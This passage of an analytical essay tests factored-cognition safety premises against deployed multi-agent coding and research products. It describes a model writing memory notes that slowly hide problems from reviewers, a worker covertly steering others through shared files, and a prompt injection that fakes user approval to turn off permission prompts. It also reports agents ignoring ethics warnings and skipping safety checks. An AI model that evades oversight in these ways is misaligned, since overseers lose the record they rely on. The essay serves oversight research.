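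The other form is a memory directory for one type of worker, which a user has to turn on in the worker's definition. Later workers of that type start with the directory's index, under the same size limit, and with instructions for reading and adding to the notes. The directory can serve one project or all of the user's projects. Turning it on also gives the worker tools for writing and editing files, so a reviewer that could previously only read files can change them.

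OpenAI's Codex gives users less of a role in the process. Its memory feature was off by default as of May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Memories*. Once a user turns it on, Codex waits until a conversation has been idle for a while, then extracts notes in the background and adds them to later sessions. The user can assign separate models to extract and consolidate the notes, so the model that writes a note may not be the one that did the work. Users can inspect the files, but OpenAI advises against relying on manual edits. One setting excludes conversations that used web search or other outside sources, which should make it harder for a false or malicious claim on a web page to become a lasting note.

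A related feature makes notes from screenshots. According to OpenAI's *Chronicle*, when Codex uses these memories in a session, OpenAI may use their contents to improve its models if the user's settings allow it. A note could then affect a model's weights, and through them workers that never read the note.

### A reviewer that reads its predecessors' notes

Anthropic's example of a worker with a memory directory is a code reviewer. It starts fresh each time, but it has instructions to record patterns, conventions and recurring problems for later reviewers.

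Suppose in March a reviewer examines payment code that ignores an error. It discovers that another program catches the error, so it writes a note: "Ignored errors in the payment code are intentional. Don't report them." In June, a programmer removes the other program. A new reviewer sees the ignored error but doesn't report it because of the note. The shop then charges some customers twice.

Whether this reviewer counts as stateless depends on whether the notes are part of the question. Each review depends only on the code, the request and the notes, so the reviewer is stateless per output. But it is not stateless per run, because earlier reviews change the notes, and the same code and request can then produce a different review in June than in March. A program that reused the March review in June would therefore sometimes give a different answer from the reviewer's.

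Ought's design has no direct equivalent, because nobody can read another workspace's scratchpad. A worker can still send the same notes by pointer, and could ask, "What is wrong with the code in #1, given the notes in #2?" That worker would have decided that the notes were relevant to this review, and the record would identify that worker. Claude Code instead gives the notes to every new reviewer automatically.

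Some evidence suggests that text left by one agent can strongly affect the next. In 2025, Anthropic built an agent to test tools with flawed descriptions. The agent tried a tool dozens of times, then rewrote its description to help others avoid the failures it had found. Later agents using the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time because they avoided most of the mistakes. Anthropic also warned that bad descriptions can send agents "down completely wrong paths". Notes in a memory directory reach later workers in much the same way. However, this test measured the effect of an intended improvement. Anthropic didn't plant a false description to see how long it would mislead later agents, so we can't use the 40% figure to estimate how often something like the payment mistake would happen.

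The case for accepting such a reviewer is that Ought objected to unobserved state, and these notes are plain text. A user can read, correct or delete them, which nobody can do with a human reviewer's memory. Anthropic recommends keeping a worker's notes inside the project, where a team can use version control to track every change to them. The team could then see when the note about payment errors appeared and what the notes contained at any later review. It could also run a review with and without the notes and compare the results.

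The first objection is the amount of text in the notes. A 25-kilobyte index file holds roughly 4,000 words of English, and any longer notes add to that. Christiano thought 10³⁰ possible inputs was probably unsafe, and that number corresponds to only about 38 words. At the same rate, the number of possible index files has more than 3,000 digits, so nobody could check them all in advance. This objection is weaker for a code reviewer than it looks, since the code is often longer than the notes and could also contain something harmful. But the code changes from one review to the next, while a harmful note can reach every reviewer until someone removes it.

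A more serious problem is that nobody has to read the notes. Claude Code displays a message such as "Saved 2 memories", but a busy user can ignore it. The evidence behind a note may also be gone, because Claude Code by default deletes its workers' transcripts after 30 days but keeps the notes. A user who investigated the double charges in June would find the instruction about payment errors, but probably not the transcript of the March review that explained it.

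The model also writes the notes for its own later use, and a person may not be able to tell what effect they will have. The note about payment errors looks sensible and was correct when the reviewer wrote it. A model with bad intentions could write notes that looked equally sensible, adding one line per review until a whole category of problems went unreported. Each reviewer would still have a fresh context, but the directory would contain the kind of long-term plan that statelessness was supposed to prevent.

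On balance, readable memory can satisfy the argument, but only if someone reads it. A team leaves little state unobserved if it reviews each change to the notes as carefully as a change to the code and keeps the transcripts that explain the notes. It would still need to check whether the reason for each note still holds. Notes that a model writes and rereads unchecked don't meet the premise, even though anyone could open the file.

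## Bounded workers: limits on task, time, tools and knowledge of the whole

In the transit comparison, four separate limits held back the biased worker who was estimating maintenance costs. A product can keep some of these limits while dropping others:

- the size of the task;
- the running time;
- the tools a worker has and its authority to use them;
- the worker's knowledge of the wider purpose.

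The definition of a bounded worker doesn't include a limit on knowledge. Such a limit also has more mixed effects than the others, because it keeps a dishonest worker from skewing decisions it has never heard of but also keeps an honest worker from objecting to them.

In Ought's design, the 15-minute time limit also restricts the size of each task and how much a worker can learn about the project behind it. Someone who did nothing but read, at 250 words a minute, would get through fewer than 4,000 words. Ought gave the example of a question about supersymmetry, a theory in particle physics. Someone new to the field probably couldn't learn enough in 15 minutes to give a good answer.

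The same clock would hardly restrict a language model. A context of 200,000 tokens holds about 150,000 words, which would take that person ten hours to read, and a model can process it within minutes. Anyone who wants AI workers as limited as Ought's has to count something else, such as tokens, tool calls or turns. (A turn is one round in which the model writes its output and the program runs any tools the model asked for.)

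### What a Claude Code worker can do by default

Suppose a user asks Claude Code why an online shop's payment tests are failing, and Claude gives the job to a general-purpose worker, the built-in type for tasks that mix exploration with changes. The worker can read the code, run the tests, edit files and rerun the tests for as many turns as it needs. It can also start other workers, perhaps one for each suspected cause, and those workers can start more.

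This table compares such a worker with Ought's. The defaults are those that Anthropic documented as of November 2026.

| Limit | Ought's worker | Claude Code worker by default | Tighter limit that a user can set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task | One question | Whatever the orchestrator's message asks for | A specialised worker with its own instructions |
| Time | About 15 minutes | No fixed number of turns | A maximum number of turns |
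| Tools and authority | Reply, take notes, ask a sub-question | Most of the main conversation's tools, and its permission mode | Lists of allowed or forbidden tools, and scripts that check commands |
| Workers of its own | As many as its budget allows | Up to three layers deep, with 20 running at once and no limit on the total | A single layer, fewer at once, or none |
| Knowledge of the purpose | The question and its pointers | The orchestrator's message and, usually, the project's instructions | The message without the project's instructions |

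Ought's workers can also start other workers, so that ability alone doesn't make a worker unbounded. But Ought's workers all share the root question's budget, which limits the size of the whole tree. Claude Code limits the depth of the tree and how many workers run at once, but a new worker can start whenever one finishes, so the total can keep growing. The program also doesn't check the limit of 20 when Claude resumes a finished worker, and doesn't enforce it at all in ultracode mode.

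When a worker reaches its turn limit, Claude Code marks the worker's output as partial, and Claude, the orchestrator, can resume the worker. Because the orchestrator can do this every time, the limit gives it a chance to stop but does not cap the worker's total turns.

Workers run in the background by default, with somewhat fewer tools than the main conversation. They can still edit files, search the web, use the command line, and use the tools of any outside services the user has connected. Claude Code removes the tool for asking the user a question, which matters for judgement, but a worker that has doubts about its task can still mention them in its report.

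A worker also inherits the main conversation's permission mode, which determines what it can do without the user's approval. The user can choose a stricter mode for a particular type of worker, but Claude Code ignores this choice if the main conversation is in one of the more permissive modes. Turning off most permission prompts in the main conversation therefore also turns them off for a worker that was set to ask first. A list of allowed tools still applies, so it is a more dependable limit.

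Users can make a worker very narrow. Anthropic advises them to grant only the permissions a worker needs, and gives the example of a worker that answers questions from a database. Before each of that worker's commands, Claude Code runs a script that blocks the command if it contains a word such as DELETE or UPDATE. With that script, a limit of ten turns and no workers of its own, such a worker would be nearly as bounded as Ought's. But somebody has to set this up for each type of worker. The premise of boundedness can therefore hold for carefully configured workers, but it fails for the general-purpose worker that Claude starts by default.

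### The relay experiments

Narrow workers are only useful if hard problems can be divided into pieces small enough for them. Ought tested this with people in 2018. Its main software, Mosaic, organised work as a tree of questions. In a progress update, Ought (2018) said it had also started a short project, Relay, to see how people would divide problems if they didn't have to use a tree.

Buck Shlegeris, who also worked on the amplification experiments with Christiano, had suggested the game. A player gets ten minutes on a programming problem, then hands it over to someone who hasn't seen it. His example was to find the smallest cube whose digits can be arranged to form exactly five cubes, counting itself. The digits of 345³, or 41,063,625, can form three. He was 75% confident he could solve the problem alone in five hours.

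Before anyone had played, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, predicted that a relay would take at least 50 times as long as one person working alone, which meant at least 250 hours, or 1,500 players. He was more hopeful about problems that take one person 45 minutes, but he thought it plausible that the fifth player would ignore the first four players' notes and work out the answer.

Ben Goldhaber ran the experiment from September to November 2018, and he and Owain Evans published the results in 2020. Players worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. A player working alone would need about 20 to 90 minutes to solve each puzzle. The players shared a document for notes and an editor for code. The relay ended when someone computed the right answer. The 103 programmers started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them, and solved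 four.

This result is less clearly a failure than it looks, because 48 hours allows only 288 ten-minute turns. The average problem got about seven turns, or 72 minutes, which is roughly what one person would have needed. Goldhaber and Evans thought relay was probably less efficient than working alone, at least with inexperienced players, but they hadn't compared the two rigorously.

The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on a problem about numbers whose neighbouring digits differ by one. They made a lot of progress, but one line of the code still had a bug when the last player finished, because nobody could find it in a ten-minute turn. One participant later explained that bugs were so hard to hand over because finding one often means understanding both the problem and the code. The same participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next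 step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which takes no knowledge of the larger problem. Ten pages of notes, by contrast, could take a whole turn to read.

Relay tested only part of what Ought proposed, because it limited each player's time but not their knowledge. Everyone could see the original problem and all the notes. In a tree, someone could have asked for the prime test as a separate question, and the person answering wouldn't have needed to read anything else. But someone would still have had to think of that question, and a tree doesn't make it obvious which small question would expose a bug.

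### Whether companies show that division fails

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, used the relay in 2022 to argue more broadly that people are bad at dividing intellectual work. He said anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen employees has seen this. He called his post a deliberately one-sided rant and said his considered opinions were usually kinder.

Wentworth mainly objected to the idea that a tree of workers avoids the faults of a bureaucracy because every worker is trying to help. Most real bureaucrats are trying to help too, he wrote, but organisations lack coordination, including people who can define the pieces of a job so that they fit together. He gave the example of a business owner and a lawyer drafting a contract. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but neither can easily pass that knowledge to the other. He expected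 an owner who was also an expert in contracts to write a much better one. He thought people still had no good general solution to this problem, despite having had strong financial reasons to solve it for centuries.

Shah replied that AI copies differ from the members of a human organisation in several ways:

- **Goals.** People in a bureaucracy often don't share its goals. An AI worker might have roughly human ability at a task without a person's other wants, and identical copies should have less office politics.
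- **Preparation.** A company has to train every employee in how to work together. With copies of one model, a developer can work out an elaborate procedure once and every copy can use it.
- **Scale.** If every worker can ask two sub-questions, 100 rounds of amplification and distillation approximate an organisation of 2¹⁰⁰ workers, which could use strategies that no human organisation can.
- **Outside rules.** Governments and the public impose rules on large organisations that small teams can ignore. Shah presumed they wouldn't do this to a tree of AI workers.

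Wentworth accepted the point about preparation and said researchers should test it. He rejected the argument from scale, because the problems of bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. He also doubted the argument about goals. Wei Dai, another participant, had pointed out that, according to economic theory, most of the waste in organisations comes from people having different interests. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who basically wanted the same thing, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

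Anthropic's Research, a commercial agent, provides some evidence for Shah's point about preparation. When its workers duplicated each other's searches, Anthropic changed the orchestrator's instructions and didn't have to retrain each worker. The change applied to every later run.

The evidence on politics favours Wentworth. In the consulting experiment by Shen and colleagues, every agent in a team ran on the same model, but agents busy with their own tasks ignored emails from agents who raised ethical concerns and left those agents out of later emails. Nobody had given them rival interests, so different roles seem to be enough to produce this behaviour. Shah's argument from scale is still untested, and a product with three layers of workers won't test it.

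Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, objected to small steps for a different reason. He thinks of understanding as a large number of processes that are mostly idle until a relevant situation triggers them. A programmer can rely on the rough rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac because other knowledge will come to mind when it is needed, for example when the code contains a file path. Byrnes compared this to a team meeting where someone sits quietly until a colleague suggests something that the quiet person tried last week. In factored cognition, he wrote, you present your report and leave the room, so you aren't there when your knowledge turns out to matter.

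He also drew on his engineering projects, where the best solution to a problem with a laser was sometimes to change the algorithm, and a problem with a chip could disappear once someone realised the users' needs weren't quite what the team had assumed. Ten people could design a complicated device together because they talked constantly and understood much of each other's work. He thought replacing them with 100 people who each spent a tenth of the time would ruin the project.

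An orchestrator partly answers Byrnes's objection because it is present throughout the task, reads every report and can compare findings across them. But it can only connect what the reports contain. A worker that noticed something odd about a file path may leave it out because it had no bearing on the worker's own task. Byrnes was only "cautiously pessimistic" and thought the approach was worth trying.

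Anthropic gives users advice that fits his view. It recommends workers for self-contained tasks that can end in a summary, and staying in one conversation for tasks that need frequent back-and-forth or where planning, implementation and testing share a lot of context.

### What recent agents add

In an early test of the language model GPT-3, the research group EleutherAI gave it arithmetic problems with nested brackets. On the simplest ones, the model was right 66% of the time when it solved one step at a time and 15% when it answered directly. With three levels of brackets, the figures were 17% and 2%. Small steps helped at every level, but their main weakness was that one wrong step was enough to spoil the answer. The problems were also easy to divide, because the brackets show where to split them.

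The agents of 2025 and 2026 have to decide for themselves how to divide a task, and they often do it well enough. The Research system found the board members that a single agent missed. Teams of eight coders built working programs to choose which patients to treat and which news articles to recommend. In one of the consulting tasks, where a bank wanted more profit from consumer loans, Shen and colleagues scored a single agent at 0.1 out of 1 on the business goal and a team using the same model at 0.8. These results are evidence against the view that dividing tasks is hopeless in general, but they don't all measure ability alone. The single agent in the bank task scored so low partly because it refused to target the most profitable customers.

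The pieces are also much larger than Ought's. A coder in one of these teams writes a whole module and has access to the shared files and the command line. The ten pages of notes that took up a relay player's whole turn would fill only a few per cent of the coder's context. Catching up is therefore much less of a problem for recent agents, but that is because each worker has far more capacity than the safety argument allows.

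Agents can also take on larger jobs than before. In 2026, Anthropic had agents propose remedies for ten kinds of alignment failure and described the results as "early positive signals" for automating this kind of work. As individual workers become more capable, developers have less reason to divide tasks finely. Long tasks whose steps are known in advance can be exceptions, since a system can give each step to several workers and let them vote. For open-ended work, success with large pieces doesn't show that small ones would have been enough.

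### What a worker can't see

A stateless worker's action depends only on its context, so if a harmless project and a harmful one send it the same message, it will behave the same way in both, whatever its values are. For example, a request to list the postcodes with the lowest incomes could come from a charity choosing where to open a clinic, or from a lender looking for people to exploit. Unless the message hints at the purpose, the worker can refuse the lender only if it also refuses the charity.

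Misuse cases that Anthropic reported in November 2025 relied on this limit.

The loan task shows how workers' limited knowledge of the whole can matter even when nobody is trying to deceive them. A single Claude Opus 4.1 agent recognised that the most profitable plan would be predatory lending and instead proposed a programme to improve customers' finances. The team's plan identified customers in low-income areas, offered them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing, and included compliance plans intended to reduce regulatory scrutiny. Shen and colleagues scored the single agent at 1.0 on ethics and the team at 0.35.

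A model assigned those scores, but people who rated a sample of 74 proposals from the ten consulting tasks also rated single agents higher on ethics. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38. The pattern was similar in the news recommender. Single agents mostly combined a model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while teams almost always left the safeguards out.

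After reading the transcripts, Shen and colleagues blamed the narrow roles for part of this. Another of their results makes that explanation less certain. They tried 90 consulting organisations, with 3 to 16 agents and different mixes of specialists and generalists, and the gap didn't depend strongly on the structure. If narrow roles were the main cause, teams of mostly specialists should have done noticeably worse. The choice of model mattered more, since the gap on the consulting tasks nearly closed with Opus 4.5.

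The sepsis experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues helps to separate what workers know from what they feel responsible for. The agents knew that the program should catch nearly all sepsis cases, but teams still caught fewer than single agents did, by about 35 percentage points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Testing the program, discovering the harm and trying to fix it explained most of the average gap, and Srinivasan and colleagues added these behaviours to their analysis one at a time:

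| Behaviour accounted for | Remaining gap, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| None | 24.1 |
| Whether any agent tested the complete program | 18.4 |
| Whether any agent also discovered the harm | 16.8 |
| Whether any agent also tried to fix it | 3.9 |

Accounting for testing and discovery, which determine whether anyone knew about the harm, removes about seven points. Accounting for attempts to fix the program as well removes another 13. These shares could change if the behaviours entered the analysis in a different order, and they depend on a model's labelling of the behaviours from transcripts. Still, ignorance of the harm doesn't seem to be the whole problem, because many coders stayed within their assigned modules even though they had the tools to change one another's files.

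Srinivasan and colleagues regard this restraint as sensible in itself, because an agent that exceeds its assigned task can also cause harm. The safety argument also requires bounded workers to leave everything outside their own task alone, and the workers in this experiment that did so took no action against a dangerous program.

Workers may also neglect the whole because looking after it costs them something. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested this with a game for two agents. Each agent must choose among several options, one of which is secretly unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. To do so, it pays a fee and gives up a reward of 0.35 for a task of its own. In one version, Malenfant scripted the partner so that the team succeeded if the agent checked and failed if it didn't. Success was worth 1 in total. If the agent's share of that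 is α and the fee is k, checking pays for the agent when

α > 0.35 + k.

With a fee of 0.10, the agent needs a share above 45%, although the pair gains from the check whatever the share.

GPT-5.6 Sol followed its own interest closely, never checking when its share was just below the threshold and always checking when it was just above. Claude Fable 5 checked in 98% of the cases where checking cost it more than it gained, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 46%. All three models had answered every question about the payoffs correctly. But Fable 5 was less generous in the full game, where the partner was another agent. It checked 56% of the time when checking was free, and only 6% when the fee was 0.15.

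Agents in this game know exactly what is at stake, so knowledge of the whole doesn't guarantee that a worker will protect it. Real workers don't receive explicit payoffs, but a turn limit could have a similar effect. A coder with ten turns that spends three testing another worker's module has only seven left for its own. A tight limit may discourage the checks that catch problems in how the modules fit together.

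A developer can keep the limits on time and tools but tell each worker what the whole project is for. In the sepsis task, the manager's written safety specification did something close to this. On average, teams with the document caught 15 percentage points more cases, teams with a designated safety lead caught 26 points more, and teams with both caught 32 points more. Coders who had the document didn't test the program or discover harm more often than those without it. Srinivasan and colleagues inferred that the document made coders more cautious within their own modules.

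Telling workers the purpose makes it easier for a dishonest worker to plan. In the transit comparison, the biased worker would know which way to skew its estimate. But if the limits on its task and tools held, it would still have only one estimate to change. For workers with such tight limits, the benefit of letting honest ones object probably outweighs the risk. A general-purpose worker in Claude Code has many more ways to act on what it learns.

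## Isolated workers: shared files, tools and messages

A worker is isolated if it affects other workers only through its recorded question and answer. In Ought's design, a worker can get information only from its question, including anything the question points to, and from the answers to its own sub-questions.

For an exact test, imagine running the same task twice. Both times a worker receives the same recorded messages m, but the other workers otherwise behave differently. They do o in the first run and o′ in the second. Let Pₒ(y | m) be the probability that the worker gives output y in the first run. The worker is isolated from the others if, for every o and o′,

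Pₒ(y | m) = Pₒ′(y | m).

Workers can pass this test and still behave alike. Two copies of a model may make the same mistake because they share weights, and two workers may agree because they read the same website. Isolation fails only if something one worker did affected the other.

A worker can also be stateless without being isolated. If it opens a file that another worker has just edited, the file's text becomes part of its context, and its output still depends only on that context. But the other worker's influence doesn't appear in the questions and answers.

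Stuhlmüller argues that every bad outcome can be traced to a sequence of steps that people endorsed, but this holds only if the recorded tree contains the whole computation. In the transit comparison, the biased worker could save a table of exaggerated risks for the second design in a shared folder. The worker assessing risks might find the table and use it in good faith. A reviewer could then endorse every question in the tree without learning that one worker had shaped two of the answers. Boundedness would also fail, because the biased worker was supposed to be able to get only one number wrong.

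An orchestrator with 20 workers has 20 recorded exchanges for a reviewer to read. If all the workers can write to the same folder, any two of them can also influence each other, and there are 190 such pairs.

### Channels between deployed workers

The workers in Anthropic's Research feature were nearly isolated in 2025, though not for safety reasons. According to Anthropic, they couldn't coordinate, and the orchestrator couldn't steer them because it waited for each set of workers to finish. Anthropic considered this a bottleneck and expected to gain from letting agents work concurrently.

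Newer products let workers send each other messages. OpenAI's multi-agent mode gives the orchestrator and its workers the same coordination actions, including one that queues a message for another agent and one that lists every agent with its status and the last task it received. A worker can therefore find out how the orchestrator divided the job, which Ought wanted to keep from its workers. The biased worker in the transit comparison could look up which worker was assessing risks and message it.

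In Claude Code, a worker with the messaging tool can resume a finished worker. According to Anthropic's guide, in an interactive session the resumed worker then reports to the worker that resumed it rather than to the main conversation, so the orchestrator might never see the report. Claude Code also has a feature for teams of agents, which Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes as experimental and off by default. Agents in a team share a task list and message one another directly.

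Direct messages are the easiest of these channels to add back to the record, because the program that carries them can log each one with its sender and recipient. A reviewer would have more to read but would know where to look. A file edit has no recipient, so nobody can tell from the edit alone which workers it will affect.

Workers usually share files. A Claude Code worker starts in the main conversation's current folder. In OpenAI's Agents API, the orchestrator and workers share one file system, and OpenAI tells developers that agents editing the same files must coordinate. A developer can avoid sharing files by giving the session no file system. In one of OpenAI's examples, two workers each summarise a set of release notes that the developer included in the request, so they don't need files.

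Workers also share connections to outside services, such as a bug tracker. Most of these connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give agents access to tools. A Claude Code worker that refers to an existing MCP connection shares it with the main conversation. In OpenAI's Agents API, workers inherit the login credentials too. One worker could post a comment on a bug, and another could mistake it for a colleague's opinion. If both use the same login, the bug tracker would show the same author for everything they wrote. Claude Code users can give one type of worker a private connection that closes when the worker finishes, but the worker's comments would stay in the bug tracker.

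Project instructions are another channel. A worker with permission to edit a project's CLAUDE.md files could change what most later workers in the same session read when they start. Stored notes can have a similar effect across sessions.

Permissions can also spread from one worker to the rest. When a background worker requests permission, Claude Code shows the user the request and the worker's name. If the user grants permission for the rest of the session, it covers the other workers too, though the user may have had only that worker's task in mind.

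Developers can also be wrong about whether their agents are isolated. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an investigation for the evaluation group METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages through shared infrastructure, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. These agents were in separate evaluation runs rather than working under one orchestrator.

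### Two correct reports and a wrong file

A shared file can cause trouble even when every worker is honest. Suppose an online shop's program calculates each customer's charge in pounds. The payment company now wants the amount in pence, and the shop wants to add a £5 delivery fee. The orchestrator assigns these two changes to different workers, who both edit the file that calculates the charge.

The first worker multiplies the price by 100 near the top of the file. To test this, it places an order for £40 of goods that the customer will collect, and the program charges 4,000 pence. The second worker read the file before this change, so it treats the amounts as pounds. Near the bottom, it adds 5 to the charge if the customer wants delivery. Its test confirms that delivery adds exactly 5 to the charge.

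If p is the price of the goods in pounds, the shop wanted to charge 100(p + 5) pence for a delivered order, but the file now calculates 100p + 5. For £40 of goods, the customer pays 4,005 pence instead of 4,500, so the shop collects five pence for each delivery rather than £5.

The first worker reports that charges are now in pence, and the second reports that it has added the delivery fee. Each also reports that its own test passes. Both tests still pass with both changes in place, so rerunning them wouldn't reveal the mistake. To find it, the orchestrator would have to read the file or test a complete order with delivery. Teams in the sepsis experiment were less likely than single agents to run that kind of test.

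### Pointers and file paths

In Ought's design, neither worker could change the file. Each would receive a pointer to it, #1, and reply with a pointer to a new version, #2 or #3. Since neither new version contains both changes, the parent would have to ask another question, such as "What is the result of combining the changes in #2 and #3?" The worker who answered might still overlook the mix of pounds and pence, but would see both changes together, and anyone reading the record could see exactly where the mistake was made.

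Deployed systems have something like a pointer. Anthropic suggests that workers save long results, such as code, reports or charts, in external storage and send the orchestrator only a short reference. This avoids what Anthropic calls a "game of telephone", in which details disappear as each agent restates what it received, and it saves the tokens the orchestrator would use to copy the results.

Ought's pointers have the same advantages, so the fact that a result bypasses the orchestrator isn't a departure from factored cognition.

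Ought's pointers refer to fixed contents, but the contents at a file path can change. Suppose a worker saves a report and sends the orchestrator its path. Before the orchestrator opens the file, another worker corrects what it believes is an error in the report. The orchestrator then reads something the first worker never wrote, although the record still shows it as the first worker's answer.

A developer could fix this fairly easily. Git, the version-tracking program that most software projects use, gives every saved version an identifier that it calculates from the contents. If workers had to send that identifier along with the path, the orchestrator would always open the version the worker meant.

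One of Ought's early programs also recorded who had read what. Workers had to type a command to open a pointer, and the command became part of the workspace's history. To get the same information from a system that uses ordinary files, a reviewer would need a log of every time a worker opened one.

### Separate working copies

Many programming tools keep workers apart by giving each one its own copy of the project. Git does this with worktrees, which Anthropic's *Run parallel sessions with worktrees* defines as separate folders that each have their own files and branch (line of versions) but share the project's history. A Claude Code user can turn on worktrees for a type of worker.

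Claude Code then checks the worker's commands and blocks those that would run in the main copy of the project or make git act on that copy. It also refuses some commands when it can't tell from their text what git would do. In PowerShell, the Windows command line, it checks only which folder the command would run in.

Separate copies would solve only part of the online shop's problem. The workers could not disturb each other's files while working, and git would record their changes separately. If both had edited the same line, git would report a conflict during the merge. But these edits are far apart, so git would combine them without a warning and produce the same wrong charge. Each copy is correct on its own, so somebody has to test the merged version.

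Anthropic's guide warns that when the teams feature is on, a worker may run in the main folder even if its definition specifies a worktree. This happens if Claude gives the worker a name, which starts it as a member of the team. Anthropic advises users to divide a team's work so that each member owns different files.

Worktrees isolate only file edits. Workers in separate worktrees can still post to the same bug tracker, and Anthropic notes that Claude can pass findings between sessions that have their own worktrees.

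### Projects built through a shared repository

In two large experiments in early 2026, many agents worked on one repository, which is a project's files together with their history.

In February, Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described how 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux operating system's kernel for three kinds of processor.

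The project had no orchestrator. Each agent worked on its own copy of the repository inside a container, an isolated environment on a computer. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file to the repository, and if two agents claimed the same task, git forced the second to choose another. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its copy and sent the result to the shared repository. The agents also kept notes there about progress and failed attempts, because every session began with an empty context. They therefore influenced each other almost entirely through shared files.

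This worked well while the agents had hundreds of separate failing tests to fix. But compiling the Linux kernel was one large task, and every agent found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Having 16 agents didn't help until Carlini found a way to divide the work. He compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC, an established one. If the kernel then failed, the problem was in the files compiled with the new compiler. The agents still had to search for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together, which is the same kind of fault as the five-pence delivery fee.

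Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents, had less success with direct coordination. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reported in January that Cursor's agents first claimed tasks in a single shared file. A lock was meant to let only one agent change the file at a time, but agents held it too long, failed to release it, or changed the file without it. Twenty agents did about as much work as two or three. Cursor replaced the lock with a simpler check, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks because none of them was responsible for the whole project.

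Cursor then divided the agents into planners, which create tasks, and workers, which carry them out. Hundreds of workers ran at once and wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a blog post with the same title as Lin's, Willison compared this division to how Claude Code uses its workers.

The later design in Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* comes close to Ought's rule. Each worker has its own copy of the repository, has no information about the larger system, and doesn't communicate with other workers. When it finishes, it sends one report to the planner that requested the task. Cursor chose this design because it got more work done, so for direct messages, at least, the more efficient choice was also the more isolated one.

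Cursor's workers conflicted over the code they shared. Cursor first required every change to be correct before it entered the shared repository. A single small error could then stop the whole system, because many workers left their tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. Cursor later accepted a small, steady rate of errors and let several agents sometimes edit the same file. It also removed an agent that checked and merged everyone's work, because hundreds of workers were waiting for it.

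At its peak, the system made about 1,000 changes to the repository per hour. If each review took two minutes, keeping up would require more than 33 people working continuously.

One could reply that a complete log makes isolation unnecessary. Cursor recorded and timestamped every message, action and command output, and could replay a session. If every influence is recorded, a reviewer can trace the exaggerated risks in the transit comparison back to the worker that saved them. This is a reasonable way to weaken the premise, and such a log would often be enough to explain a failure after it happened.

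But the safety argument depends on people endorsing the steps, and the run involved 10 million tool calls. At ten seconds each, one person would need more than three years without a break to look at them all. Cursor used its own AI product to search the logs for patterns. This is practical, but an overseer who relies on it has to trust that model's interpretation. Isolation would keep the record short as well as complete, because the reviewer would need to read only the questions and answers.

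### How much a message can carry

Even perfect isolation would leave the danger of harmful messages, which Christiano hoped to reduce by limiting what a worker can see. Ought considered how much information each message should hold, which it called bandwidth. In most of its examples, a question or answer was only a sentence or two. Ought thought short messages would make the work easier to automate and reduce a class of security vulnerabilities. It expected the best length to be at least slightly longer than in its examples and wanted experiments with people to inform the choice.

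Commercial developers have good reasons to prefer longer messages. Short instructions caused the duplicated searches in Anthropic's Research feature. Cursor asks workers to report concerns, departures from the plan and other findings along with the result, so that planners can respond to surprises. A strict length limit could remove an honest worker's warning along with an attacker's instructions.

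Such instructions can come from outside the system. In a prompt injection, someone puts text in a web page or document hoping that an AI agent will obey it. Suppose the worker researching Nvidia's board opens a page containing instructions for AI agents to report that the user has approved turning off all permission prompts. The worker includes this claim in its report, perhaps only because it looks important. The orchestrator hasn't read the page, so it may mistake the claim for the worker's own finding. If the orchestrator accepts the claim, it could pass it on to every worker it creates afterwards. This could happen even if all the workers were perfectly isolated, because each message would travel through a permitted channel.

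Claude Code has some protection against this. According to Anthropic, it scans each worker's final report before the orchestrator reads it and can make two kinds of change:

- If the text imitates Claude Code's own messages, or the start of a turn in the conversation, Claude Code inserts a backslash so that the imitation reads as ordinary text.
- If the report imitates one of Claude Code's special tags or mentions settings that turn off permission prompts, Claude Code adds a warning line at the top.

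The orchestrator also receives the report under a header saying that any instructions or approvals in it come from the worker and carry no authority from the user. In the Nvidia example, this header would contradict the false approval even if the page described the settings too vaguely for the scan to detect. Users can also turn on auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of most permission prompts. That model also reviews the worker's actions and report before the orchestrator receives the report.

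The scan marks text that matches particular patterns. It never removes anything or judges whether text is malicious. An ordinary sentence such as "The complete list of directors is on this other site" would therefore pass unmarked, even if an attacker controlled the site. If the orchestrator acts on such a sentence, Claude Code's usual permission checks still apply. Anthropic says the scan is no substitute for limiting what a worker can reach.

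A report that only refers to a file is also a problem because the scan covers the report but not the file. The orchestrator later reads the file with its own tools, and the file may contain far more text.

Developers could limit a worker's replies according to what it reads. A worker that opens unknown web pages could reply in a fixed form, such as a list of names with one source each, and a program could reject anything else. An attacker could still get a false name into a list of Nvidia's board members, but would have little room to add instructions. Workers that read only the project's own files could write longer reports and raise concerns in their own words. Those files would have to be trustworthy, though, and in most current systems other workers can edit them.

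## Readable decomposition: who can see the plan, instructions and reasoning

The fourth premise of the safety argument is that people can read the decomposition. In Ought's tree this takes no special effort, because a worker can delegate only by writing a question, and the program stores every question. An orchestrator produces three kinds of text when it divides a task:

- the list of subtasks;
- the instructions it sends to each worker;
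- the reasoning that led it to choose those subtasks and instructions.

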